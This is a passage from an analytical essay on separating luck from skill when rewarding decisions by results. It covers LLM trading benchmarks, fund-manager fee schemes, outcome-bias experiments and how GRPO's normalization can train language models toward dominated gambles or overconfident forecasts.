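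Four draws give only a rough estimate of this luck share. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.98, and adding draws would narrow it more than adding attempts. The remaining quarter includes the model's inconsistency and cases where the same bad luck ruins one attempt but not another, so it doesn't measure skill alone.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, used this method on a small model that handled customer requests with simulated office tools, some of which failed at random. With eight draws and eight attempts for each of 16 tasks, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. Sakib set the failure rate high enough for luck to matter, so the share may be much lower in other environments. When a model learns to behave more consistently, its own part of the variation shrinks, so the luck share rises even though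 the environment is no more random.

### Investment advice

It takes a long record to tell whether an investment adviser's average return is good. This is true even though investment looks like the easiest kind of strategic advice to grade by results, since prices arrive every day and the score is in money. The return for a year depends on the prices at its start and end, so checking prices every hour in between adds almost no information about the average.

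Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns. According to *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019), an investor with 12 monthly returns needs an annual ratio of 1.69 to count as skilled at 94% confidence, while one with a ten-year record needs only 0.50. The target ratio matters as well as the length of the record. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) tests 33 indices and finds that 29 had a ratio above zero with 95% confidence, but only nine had one above 0.5. A ratio above zero is easy to reach, since anyone who holds shares in a rising market will have one.

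A fair grade for stock-picking therefore has to exclude what the adviser earned just by being in the market. Analysts estimate a portfolio's exposures, meaning how strongly it moves with the whole market and with broad styles, such as favoring fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha, the average return that the exposures don't explain, is the usual measure of skill at picking stocks.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) applied this to AI models with rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays the US stock market of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Every fifth trading day, a model receives prices and news for 56 large companies and chooses what to buy and sell. Wang analysed 91 runs of six models from four vendors. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were 8.7 percentage points apart. But two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only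 in the random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by about as much, 5.4 points, although small changes to the code may have contributed.

A typical difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. At that level of variation, about five runs of each model would be enough to detect a gap of 8.7 points, but detecting a gap of 2 points would take more than 80. Four of the six models had average returns between 6.3% and 8.1% in 2026. The top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only one run in that comparison, so its position is very weak evidence that it is better than the other three.

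More seeds would improve the ranking for 2026, but they wouldn't show how the models would do in a different market. Every run in a period has the same crashes and rallies, so even a thousand runs would average out only the models' inconsistency, not the luck of that year. In 2022, when the S&P 500 fell by 18.6%, all six models kept more than half of their money out of stocks on an average day and lost less than the index on average. That might look like good judgment, but the same caution made them trail the index in the 2026 rally.

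Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, measured by the size of its parts. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. For a single run this is weak evidence against skill, because a year of daily returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points in the annual alpha, so only an alpha of at least about 14% a year would have been significant. A model that really added 3% a year would be an excellent investor, but an 80% chance of detecting its skill would require about 45 years of such data. The average alpha across all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models as a group are unlikely to have had useful skill.

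Wang also graded the 9,101 individual purchases and sales by comparing each stock's performance over the next five days with that of random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The models' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected if the models had no skill. The spread was slightly wider than chance would produce, with seven runs above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. Scoring individual decisions gives the grader far more data than one return per run, but the decisions are not independent, because they fall on only about 144 dates and a surprise on any of those dates affects many of them. Wang's tests of the average return per decision therefore treat all decisions on the same day as one cluster.

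*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a longer record from a different market. Its benchmark, KTD-Fin, had ten models trade large Chinese stocks over 548 trading days, with company names and dates hidden so the models couldn't rely on memory of what had happened. The paper split each return into a part common to the whole market, a part from investment styles, and a part from selecting individual stocks. The selection part was negative for nine of the ten models and 0.2% for the other, Claude Opus 4.7.

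The models ranked very differently by selection than by return. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return, 61%, but came sixth on selection, where it lost about 15 points. Claude Opus 4.7 came fourth on return and first on selection, but its selection lead over Qwen3.6-Plus was only 0.9 points, far too small to mean anything if the margin of error was at all like Wang's. The bottom of the selection ranking is more convincing. Four models lost between 38 and 78 points through selection while earning much the same as the others from the market and from styles. They also traded far more than the other six, which a grader could have noticed without waiting two years for the results.

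These findings are less surprising when compared with the record of human fund managers. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels cite a 2010 study by Barras and colleagues, who estimated that 75.4% of funds had just enough skill to cover their costs, 24% had less, and 0.6% were truly skilled. Suppose a test detects 80% of the truly skilled funds and wrongly passes 2.5% of those that only cover their costs. Because skill is so rare, only about one in five of the funds that pass will be truly skilled, even if none of the worst funds pass. A statistically significant record is therefore still more likely to be due to luck than skill.

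### Short live contests

Some benchmarks have models trade in real time, so the models can't have seen the answers, but the records are short. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days in the autumn of 2025. Their returns on US stocks ranged from 1.8% to 6.3%. Most of the models had annual volatility of about 10%, or a standard deviation of about 4.5% over 50 days. The gap between the best and worst returns was therefore about as large as the ordinary luck in one model's return. The models chose from the same 15 stocks, so they shared some of that luck, and the gaps between them are less noisy than this comparison suggests, but they still depend on which of those stocks happened to rise that autumn.

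The same models also bet on Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events such as elections and interest-rate decisions. Their Sharpe ratios there had almost no correlation with their ratios in stocks. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks and lost 34% on Polymarket. Yu and his coauthors conclude that each market needs its own strategy. They may be right, but two scores that are mostly luck will also be almost uncorrelated, even if the same skill underlies both. With a reliability of 0.1 in each market, the expected correlation would be 0.1 at most. Running both contests for another 50 days would help to show which explanation is correct, because the models' ranks within each market should persist if skill in each is real but different.

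Adjusting for risk can make rankings based on a short record less stable. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested 12 trading strategies, five of them run by language models, on artificial price histories with only 12 decisions each, then ranked them again under different assumptions about delays and trading costs. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement in volatile markets was 0.70 for rankings by total return and 0.21 for rankings by Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio requires an estimate of risk, and with only 12 returns, a single unusual one can change that estimate considerably. The 0.21 figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.52.

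Because the price histories were artificial, Xue could also run the language models repeatedly on the same history. The models' own inconsistency accounted for about 17% of the variance on average, which leaves a luck share of roughly 83%. Nobody can measure this in a live market, because each day happens only once, and a model released next year can't trade on the days when its predecessors competed.

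An engineer can replay old markets as many times as the budget allows, but the model may already know what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Showing the model the real company names did not improve its forecasts in the benchmark, so its memory seems to have distorted the results little in this case. An engineer replaying other events would have to test again for distortion from memory.

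## Choosing a reward that does not pay for gambling

A client who will never see 36 results per adviser still has to pay the advisers, and often pays them by results. Luck then affects their pay, but whether this encourages gambling depends on how pay changes as the result gets better or worse.

The safest shape is a straight line. If x is the result, the client pays

R(x) = a + b·x

where a is a fixed salary and b is the adviser's share of every gain and every loss. The average reward is then a + b·E[x], where E[x] is the expected value of the result, so the spread of the results makes no difference. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 5, this is why a fixed share pays a habitual gambler only half as much as a cautious adviser.

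No other shape makes the spread irrelevant for every possible gamble. If the line bends, the average reward for a modest risk is approximately

E[R(x)] ≈ R(μ) + ½·R″(μ)·σ²

where μ is the average result, σ² is its variance, and R″ is positive where the line bends upward and negative where it bends downward. An upward bend pays the adviser for variance itself, and a downward bend charges for it.

The result has to be measured by what the client values, which may not be money. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million should score that loss as far more than ten times as bad as a $1 million loss, and pay the adviser in proportion to the score. The rule also assumes that the adviser cares only about his average pay. Holmström's risk-averse agent dislikes variation in his income, so a large share of one big deal may lead him to refuse risks that would be good for the client. A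 smaller share, or a share of many unrelated deals, would reduce that problem.

### Bonuses without penalties

Suppose the safe option yields 1, and the client pays a bonus of 20% of any amount above that but charges nothing for a shortfall. The cautious adviser never earns a bonus. The gambler earns 0.8 one time in ten, or 0.08 on average, for choosing the worse option. If the client also charged 20% of any shortfall, the gambler would lose 0.2 the other nine times and average −0.10.

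It is hard to charge advisers for losses, because they can leave or run out of money. Hedge funds commonly keep about 20% of returns above a benchmark and refund nothing after a bad year. Many have a "high-water mark", meaning investors pay no new performance fee until the fund has recovered its earlier losses. This would work as a delayed penalty if everyone stayed, but after poor performance investors tend to withdraw their money and managers tend to close the fund. An investor in several funds also pays full fees to the funds that gain, with no deduction for those that lose. Cornish, who runs an investment firm, cites research by Ben-David, Birru and Rossi in which hedge funds collected $4.4 billion in performance fees for 2008, a year when they lost $147.1 billion overall.

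Clients can create the same incentive without any contract. In a laboratory experiment in Tilburg, 67 agents each decided how much of a principal's 100 points to put into a risky asset. The asset had a one-in-three chance of making a 250% profit and otherwise lost the whole investment. The principal knew how much the agent invested and could give the agent up to 100 points from a separate fund. The pairs stayed together for five rounds, so principals had a practical reason to reward the decisions they wanted repeated.

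Principals who had to choose the reward before seeing the result gave about 19 points on average, whichever way the investment later went. Those who saw the result first gave 28.78 points after good luck and 10.54 after bad. After a success, the reward rose by 0.46 points for each extra point invested, but after a failure the amount invested made no significant difference to the reward.

Since one investment in three succeeded, an agent's expected reward rose by roughly 0.15 points for each extra point risked, which encouraged risk-taking. This may have done little harm in Tilburg, where the asset's expected return was about 17% and a client who didn't mind risk would have wanted a large investment. But the same pattern of pay would reward an agent for investing in an asset that lost money on average.

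Telling the agent what to do doesn't solve the problem. In a related experiment in Heidelberg, principals first named the investment strategy they wanted. They were later more satisfied with agents who didn't follow it but were lucky than with agents who followed it but were unlucky.

### Targets and win counts

A bonus for meeting a target treats every result as a pass or a fail. In the running example, a target of 1 favors the safe option, which always meets it, but a target of 2 favors the gamble, because the safe option never reaches it. A client who raises the target from 1 to 2 to encourage ambition therefore makes the worse option the only way to earn the bonus.

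Less extreme choices have the same problem. Suppose one plan's results average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, another's average 8 with a standard deviation of 6, and both follow bell curves. If the target is 12, the worse plan meets it 25% of the time and the better one 16%. If the target is 8, the better plan meets it 84% of the time and the worse one 50%. An annual target can therefore encourage advisers who are behind in December to be reckless and those who are ahead to be timid.

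Some graders effectively use the alternative as the target, and ask only whether the chosen option beat it. This can reward a choice that is worse for everybody. In the following example, the three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Option B | 19 | 29 | 9 | 19 |

Suppose option A pays 10, 20 and 30 in three equally likely states, and option B pays 19, 29 and 9. B gives an equal chance of 9, 19 or 29, each 1 less than the matching amount from A, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Yet B pays more in the first two states, so a grader who rewards whichever option turned out better will favor B two times in three. Rewarding in proportion to the margin would avoid the mistake, since A falls short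 of B by 9 in two states and beats it by 21 in the third, for an average margin of +1.

Even a small outcome bias is enough to produce this result. Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, models a grader who gives weight λ to the difference between the actual payoffs and weight 1 − λ to the difference between the averages. If the grader values money in proportion to its amount, then in states 1 and 2 an agent who chose A gets the bonus only if

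−9λ + 1·(1 − λ) > 0

which requires λ to be below 0.1. A grader who gives actual payoffs any more weight than that will reward B in two states out of three, while fully accepting that A has the higher average.

Loewenfeld tested the prediction at the Toulouse School of Economics. In one task, the better option paid €19.98, €10.76 or €1.54 and the worse one paid €1.09, €19.53 or €10.31 in the same three states, so the worse option paid more in two of them. For every combination of choice and state, the 73 principals decided whether to give a €10 bonus to their own agent or to another agent picked at random, so they saved nothing by withholding it. Their decisions gave an agent a 61% chance of the bonus for choosing the better option and a 67% chance for choosing the worse one. When Loewenfeld rearranged the same payoffs so that the better option usually paid more, agents had a higher chance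 of the bonus for choosing it.

The principals did not prefer the worse option themselves. In the task where the worse option earned more bonuses, 22 of the 73 principals were more likely to reward it, even though they chose the better option when they later decided for themselves. Another 68 principals had to set the bonus without knowing the result. Across the main tasks, they gave the bonus 86% of the time for the better option and 34% of the time for the worse one.

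Most agents expected this bias. In the two tasks where the better option's advantage was smallest, a majority believed the worse option was more likely to earn them the bonus when it usually won. But most agents still chose the better option, including most of those who thought it would cost them the bonus. Loyalty to the principal is not a very convincing explanation, because many of these agents would have had to care more about the principal's money than their own. Economics students and agents who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to follow the incentive, which suggests that some of the others hadn't thought it through.

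If so, practice might make the problem worse. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a plan for an online experiment with 880 participants. In one version, agents repeated each choice 15 times and learned after each one whether they had received the bonus. The perverse incentive appeared online too, even when principals could influence what their own agent did next. It persisted when principals were shown what their bonuses encouraged and allowed to revise their decisions. Across the laboratory and online experiments, agents' choices reflected the incentive, mainly because of agents who scored high on reflective thinking. A bad reward is therefore a greater risk for a client with experienced, calculating advisers than the results from the first group of students suggest.

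### Prizes for the best result

In the earlier example of ten cautious advisers and ten gamblers, one of the gamblers comes top 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If ties are broken at random, each gambler has a 6.5% chance of winning the prize and each cautious adviser has a 3.5% chance. A cautious adviser would therefore be more likely to win the prize by gambling.

If advisers keep switching as long as it improves their own chances, 17 of the 20 end up as gamblers. By then, so many are competing for a lucky win that the other three do better to play safe and hope every gamble fails. The average result per client falls to 0.575, compared with 1 if everyone had played safe. Training algorithms that rank or rescale a model's rewards can create a similar incentive.

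The prize-winner's advice is also a poor guide for other clients, because only a gamble can produce a result of 5. The advisers with the second-best result, 1, all chose the better option, so a client who wants to copy good decisions should copy theirs.

Variance matters more when there are more competitors. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms with different averages and variances compete for the top rank. In a very large field, the winner is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average. For example, suppose one adviser's results average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If only these two compete, the better adviser wins 67% of the time. But winning in a large field takes an exceptional result, and the weaker adviser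 is about 17 times as likely to score above 4.

The top performers may be less skilled than those just below them even if nobody chose to gamble. Liu and Tsay explain a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which success depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success. In the model, people differ more in the strength of this reinforcement than in merit. Exceptional results therefore tend to come from early luck and strong reinforcement, and the second-best performers have the highest average merit.

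Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 music chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. Acts that reached the top 20 were expected to get no higher than about 40 to 45 with their next single. Musicians and strategic advisers have different careers, so these figures don't apply to consultancies. But a consultancy whose one famous success attracts the richest and most capable clients has a similar advantage, and its later results will make its advice look better than it is.

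Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that repeated selection can raise the survivors' average skill at first and eventually lower it, even in a simple model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking. So a firm that keeps dismissing the advisers with the worst results can't assume that each round improves the staff.

Rankings can affect advice even when no prize depends directly on results. In another laboratory experiment, decision-makers chose between a low-risk and a high-risk option with the same average payoff, knowing which one the client preferred. The client saw the choice and its result, then rated the decision-maker, whose pay depended on how those ratings compared with other decision-makers'. When clients saw only their own result, 76.1% of choices matched the client's preference. When clients also saw a list ranking every client's result, they gave more weight to luck in their ratings,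 and only 56.5% of choices matched.

The list contained no information about whether the decision-maker had chosen well, so a fair client would have ignored it. But biased ratings were probably only part of the cause. In a version with fixed pay, the list hardly changed the ratings, but the share of matching choices still fell from 75.7% to 66.0% because decision-makers took more risk.

### Disasters too rare to appear in the record

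A strategy that gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the other 1% has an average result of about −1. Over 20 cases, it has an 82% chance of producing only gains (0.99²⁰). A grader would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. The usual calculation of reliability does not reveal this risk, because it estimates luck from the variation in past results, and 20 identical gains have no variation.

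In principle, a proportional reward still deals with this. Among the 18% of advisers whose 20 cases include a disaster, the total loss averages about 200, and their share of that loss would outweigh all the rewards the other advisers received for their gains. But this works only if the client is still tracking results when the disaster comes and the adviser can pay, so an annual bonus can't account for a risk that takes ten years to show.

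Skipping a precaution produces a similar pattern of results. Loewenfeld gives the example of a politician who must decide whether to build a dike. In most years there is no flood, so the dike looks like a waste of money, and voters who judge by results will usually favor the politician who didn't build it.

A trader in financial markets can create a hidden disaster on purpose. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical man called Oz who has no investment skill. He raises $100 million, promises to beat government bonds by 10% a year, and puts the money into bonds that yield 4%. He also sells options, contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if a certain event, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens by the end of the year. The event has a 10% probability, and each option sells for $100,000. By investing the proceeds as well, Oz can cover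 the payouts on 111 options.

The fund earns about 15.5% for the year if the event doesn't happen and loses almost everything if it does. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. He has a 59% chance of five good years in a row (0.9⁵), after which he can close the fund without anyone discovering what he did. His expected earnings over those five years are more than $19 million.

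The method works for any record a manager wants to imitate. To make a fund grow to x times what the benchmark would have produced, the manager sells fairly priced bets that leave it at that level with probability 1/x and wipe it out otherwise. The average, x × 1/x = 1, is exactly what the benchmark would have earned. Over several years the probabilities multiply:

| Apparent excess return per year | Chance of surviving 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
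|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

More frequent reports wouldn't help, because a manager can imitate a skilled rival's daily returns as easily as the annual ones, with the same overall chance of survival.

Foster and Young then test the usual remedies. If investors pay managers only after ten years, an unskilled manager who imitates a 3% excess return still has a 74% chance of collecting the same payment as a skilled one. If managers must invest some of their own money in the fund, an unskilled manager loses nothing on average, because the bets are fair.

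Penalties for poor results are the most promising remedy, but they have to be enforceable, so the manager must deposit the largest possible penalty, δ, in advance. Let X be the total growth relative to the benchmark. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained δ(X − 1), so the fee must be larger than that to attract her. An unskilled manager collects the fee with probability 1/X and loses the deposit with probability 1 − 1/X. He will enter if

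fee × 1/X > δ(1 − 1/X)

Multiplying both sides by X gives fee > δ(X − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about average pay therefore also keeps out skilled managers.

A fee that takes the same share of gains and losses lies exactly on this boundary. If the manager deposits that share of the fund's initial value, an unskilled manager earns nothing on average, however much he gambles. But a skilled manager earns only what she could have made by investing the deposit herself, so a proportional reward gives her no reason to apply.

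Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, are more hopeful about symmetric fees. In their model, tying fees symmetrically to a suitable benchmark leads managers toward the risk the investor wants, and the investor gets nearly all the value of the managers' private information. The two results are compatible because all the managers in this model have such information, so the fee has to guide their choices but doesn't have to identify frauds.

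Screening should also be easier outside finance, because a skill such as treaty negotiation doesn't help a person profit from her own deposit the way a fund manager's skill does. An AI model in training has no deposit to invest and can't turn down the job, so an engineer can give it a negative reward of any size.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled fund managers using only their past returns. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks, which let investors take back bonuses already paid, will not stop managers from gaming the scheme unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. An investor who knew about Oz's 111 options could recognize the gamble before the crash.

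### When failure costs more than success earns

The opposite mistake, punishing failure too heavily, makes advisers too cautious. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average of +7. If a success improves the adviser's career by 1 and a failure damages it by 10, recommending the plan damages the adviser's career by 0.1 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1). Advising against it does no damage, so the adviser does better to say no, and the client gives up an average gain of 7. With these odds, the adviser does better to say no whenever a failure hurts their career more than nine times as much as a success helps it.

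Some graders overreact more to good outcomes, and others to bad ones. When 297 people in an online survey rated a financial adviser's decision, good luck raised their ratings more than bad luck lowered them. In Baron and Hershey's test of choices between two equally good medical procedures, nearly all the error in the ratings came after failures. Financial advisers who expect the first kind of grading have a reason to take more risk, while physicians who expect the second have a reason to avoid risky operations that would help their patients. Two sets of hypothetical cases can't establish a general difference between medicine and finance, so anyone designing a reward should measure whether their own graders overreact more to successes or to failures.

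Caution protects an adviser best when nobody finds out how the rejected option would have turned out. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) had agents choose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of a principal, who then divided money between the agent and a third person. Principals blamed agents for the lottery's outcome even when the agents had chosen the safe asset. A share's price remains public after an adviser rejects it, but nobody can show how much a rejected merger would have earned, so defensive advice is probably more common for mergers.

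Counting successes can cause excessive caution as well as recklessness. A research project that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of returning 20 gains 1 on average. A grader who counts successes would reject it because it usually fails, and would approve the strategy with the hidden disaster because it succeeds 99% of the time. Loewenfeld suggests that outcome bias may help explain why organisations are reluctant to fund research with a low chance of a very high return.

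### How to recognise a bad reward

Each of these rewards tends to leave signs in the record. Those signs can have innocent causes, so they are a reason to examine the decisions themselves before changing anyone's pay.

| Shape of the reward | Behavior it favors | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of every gain and loss | The choice with the best average result | Over many cases, the best-paid advisers are those whose clients gain most on average |
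| Bonus for gains, no charge for losses | Larger stakes, even in bad gambles | Total bonuses stay high in years when clients lose money overall |
| Fixed target | Gambling when behind, playing safe when ahead | Results bunch just above the target, and risk rises near the deadline among those below it |
| Reward for beating the alternative, whatever the margin | Frequent small wins with occasional large losses | A high success rate with a poor average result |
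| Prize for the top rank | High variance | This year's winners often finish near the bottom next year |
| Payment before rare losses can appear | Hidden disasters and neglected precautions | Unusually smooth gains that nobody can explain from the adviser's positions or plans |
| Failure punished more than success is rewarded | Inaction and defensive advice | Very few failures, and many rejected plans with good expected values |

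## Training a language model on results

Rewarding an adviser in proportion to results gives the right incentive if the adviser cares about average pay. When a language model is trained on the same reward, some training methods change it so that it is no longer proportional to results.

Luck affects the reward even in very simple tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. The right forecast for heads is 50%, but the coin lands either heads or tails. If the penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25, while a forecast of 60% gets 0.16 after heads and 0.36 after tails. The 60% forecast's penalty is only 0.01 higher on average, but half the time it is 0.09 lower.

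### Luck in the plain policy gradient

The simplest method is the policy gradient. After each rollout, the training algorithm changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

where a is the choice the model made, π(a) is the probability the model gave that choice, R is the reward and b is the baseline, so R − b is the advantage. The last factor, ∇ log π(a), is the direction that makes the choice more likely.

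Now write the reward as R = Q(a) + ε, where Q(a) is the expected value of the choice and ε is luck. For any given choice, luck averages zero, because a lasting advantage would be part of Q(a). Its average effect on the update is therefore

E[ε · ∇ log π(a)] = E[ E[ε | a] · ∇ log π(a) ] = 0

Good and bad luck push the parameters in opposite directions along the same line, so they cancel over many rollouts, even if one option involves much more luck than another. The baseline also cancels, because the probabilities of all the choices add up to 1 and can't all rise together. For this to hold, the baseline must not depend on the rollout's own reward (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*). Some algorithms therefore use the average reward of the other rollouts as the baseline. Including the rollout's own reward only shrinks the average update,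 multiplying it by (G − 1)/G in a group of G rollouts.

Luck still adds noise to the updates. Suppose the model faces the choice between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 5, gambles half the time, and has its log-odds of gambling as its only parameter. The baseline is the average reward, 0.75. A winning gamble then moves the log-odds by +2.125, a losing one by −0.375, and a safe choice by −0.125. The average update is −0.125, which correctly makes gambling less likely, but the standard deviation of a single update is 0.53. The engineer needs about 72 rollouts before the average update is two standard errors below zero.

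A training run can end badly even if its updates are correct on average. The average push away from the gamble is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of gambling. If a few early wins raise p from 50% to 99%, the push becomes about 25 times weaker, because the model rarely chooses the safe option and there are few safe results to compare with the gamble's.

Grading errors don't average to zero in the same way, because an error can only lower a correct attempt's score or raise a wrong one's. Suppose the grader randomly fails a fraction ρ⁻ of correct attempts and passes a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the average update then keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ times its error-free size. If both error rates are 10%, the update is 80% of that size.

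### Dividing by the spread of the group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several rollouts of the same task and calculates each one's advantage as

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Dividing by the standard deviation puts small and large deals on the same scale, but it also removes information about how much a choice gained or lost. For example, if two rollouts have rewards r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the larger, each reward is (r₁ − r₂)/2 away from the average, and the standard deviation is also (r₁ − r₂)/2. So the better rollout always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the difference is a cent or a million dollars. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation give ±0.71 instead, again for every pair.) Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also note, in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO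 Plays a Tournament*, that with two rollouts the division keeps only the sign of the difference.

Suppose one rollout plays safe and the other gambles. The rollout with the better result scores +1 and the other scores −1. If the gamble gives the better result with probability w, its average score is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so training favors whichever option wins more than half the time. Pairs in which both rollouts gamble don't affect the choice, because the +1 and the −1 cancel.

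GRPO with two rollouts can teach a model to take bad gambles. For example, the model might choose between a sure 1 and a gamble that yields 1.1 with probability 60% and −5 with probability 40%. The gamble averages 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.34, but it wins 60% of the comparisons, so the average push toward it is +0.2 and the model learns to gamble. GRPO with two rollouts can also make the model too cautious. A research project that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of returning 20 gains 1 on average, but it beats doing nothing only one time in ten, so the model learns to reject it.

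These figures, and those below for larger groups and shared luck, are original calculations from GRPO's formula, not findings from a published training run.

Larger groups reduce the problem if each rollout has its own luck. When both wins and losses from gambling appear in the same group, a loss of 6 relative to the safe option counts for much more than a win of 0.1. But when only one rollout in the group gambles, its advantage is +√(G − 1) if it wins and −√(G − 1) if it loses, whatever the amounts. In a group of eight that is ±2.65. A cautious model that rarely gambles will therefore get a push toward gambling at any group size, since the lone gamble wins 60% of the time. The average update reaches zero only when gambles are common enough for some groups to contain several:

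| Rollouts per group | Share of gambles where training settles | Model's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | −1.34 |
| 4 | 45% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 6% | 0.85 |

*SocialRL* (2026) gives a general result that fits this pattern: with independent rollouts, GRPO's bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/G.

### When the whole group has the same luck

Larger groups don't help if all the rollouts share their luck. In the earlier choice, option A pays 10, 20 or 30 in three equally likely states and option B pays 19, 29 or 9, so B is worse for everybody. B still beats A in two of the three states when the rollouts share a state. If each rollout draws its own state, B beats A in only three of the nine combinations, and training with two rollouts favors A. When luck is independent, a dominated option never wins more than half the time.

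If both rollouts face the same state, B wins two times in three. The average push toward B is 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3, so the model learns to choose the dominated option. The same happens in a group of any size. Each state has only two possible rewards, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that in that case the advantages depend only on how many rollouts received each reward, so B's win by 9 counts as much as A's win by 21.

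In forecasting, the rollouts in a group share the same luck because they are all scored against the same event. Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening. A forecast of 99% beats the honest forecast of 60% whenever the event happens. But under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the 99% forecast averages −1.85 and the honest one −0.67. Rewards proportional to the score would therefore favor the honest forecast, while GRPO with two rollouts would favor the 99% forecast 60% of the time.

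Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this kind of overconfidence in training. They first trained a minimal forecaster on 20 categories of question with known odds. With GRPO, it ended up giving the most extreme forecasts available, 1% for any category whose true probability was below 50% and 99% for any above. The average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequencies was 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the gap was 0.002.

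They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, using four rollouts per question. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so an engineer who only counted correct predictions would have missed the problem. The problem is serious for advice that depends on probabilities. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives the same explanation, that dividing by the spread weakens the rare, large penalties that teach a forecaster not to be overconfident.

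### Removing the division

Without the division, the two rollouts get plus and minus half the difference between their rewards. In the example with a possible loss of 5, the average push toward the gamble changes from +0.2 to −1.17. In the three-state example with a shared state, the average push toward B goes from +1/3 to −0.5. Both changes correct the model's preference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the undivided update equals the leave-one-out version of the plain method, apart from a constant, so luck again averages out.

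When a model is rewarded in dollars, a few very large deals can dominate training. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* points out that forecasting scores between 0 and 1 limit this instability, whereas unbounded rewards don't. An engineer can stabilize training by dividing every dollar reward by one fixed number chosen in advance. Capping the largest rewards would also stabilize training, but the reward would no longer be proportional to the dollars gained or lost, so the model would undervalue rare large gains or ignore the size of rare large losses.

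The division isn't always harmful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it helped when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference in mathematics, where answers were simply right or wrong. The two-rollout formula explains why. If the gamble succeeds with probability s and the safe option with probability t, and their luck is independent, the average push toward the gamble is

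s(1 − t) − t(1 − s) = s − t

which has the right sign, because there are no differences in size to lose. This may also be why very small groups can work well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of two matched groups of 16 in a paper called *It Takes Two*, and explains the result with right-or-wrong rewards. It would be unwise to expect the same from groups of two when the reward is the profit on a deal.

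Removing the division also doesn't help if the reward compares the rollouts with each other. Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the group average then trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in the group, even if the group does worse overall. For example, an engineer might reward each proposal by the share of the group's other proposals it beats. The group's total reward is then fixed, so the model can't raise the average, but GRPO still trains it to produce whatever wins comparisons.

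### Giving rollouts the same chance events

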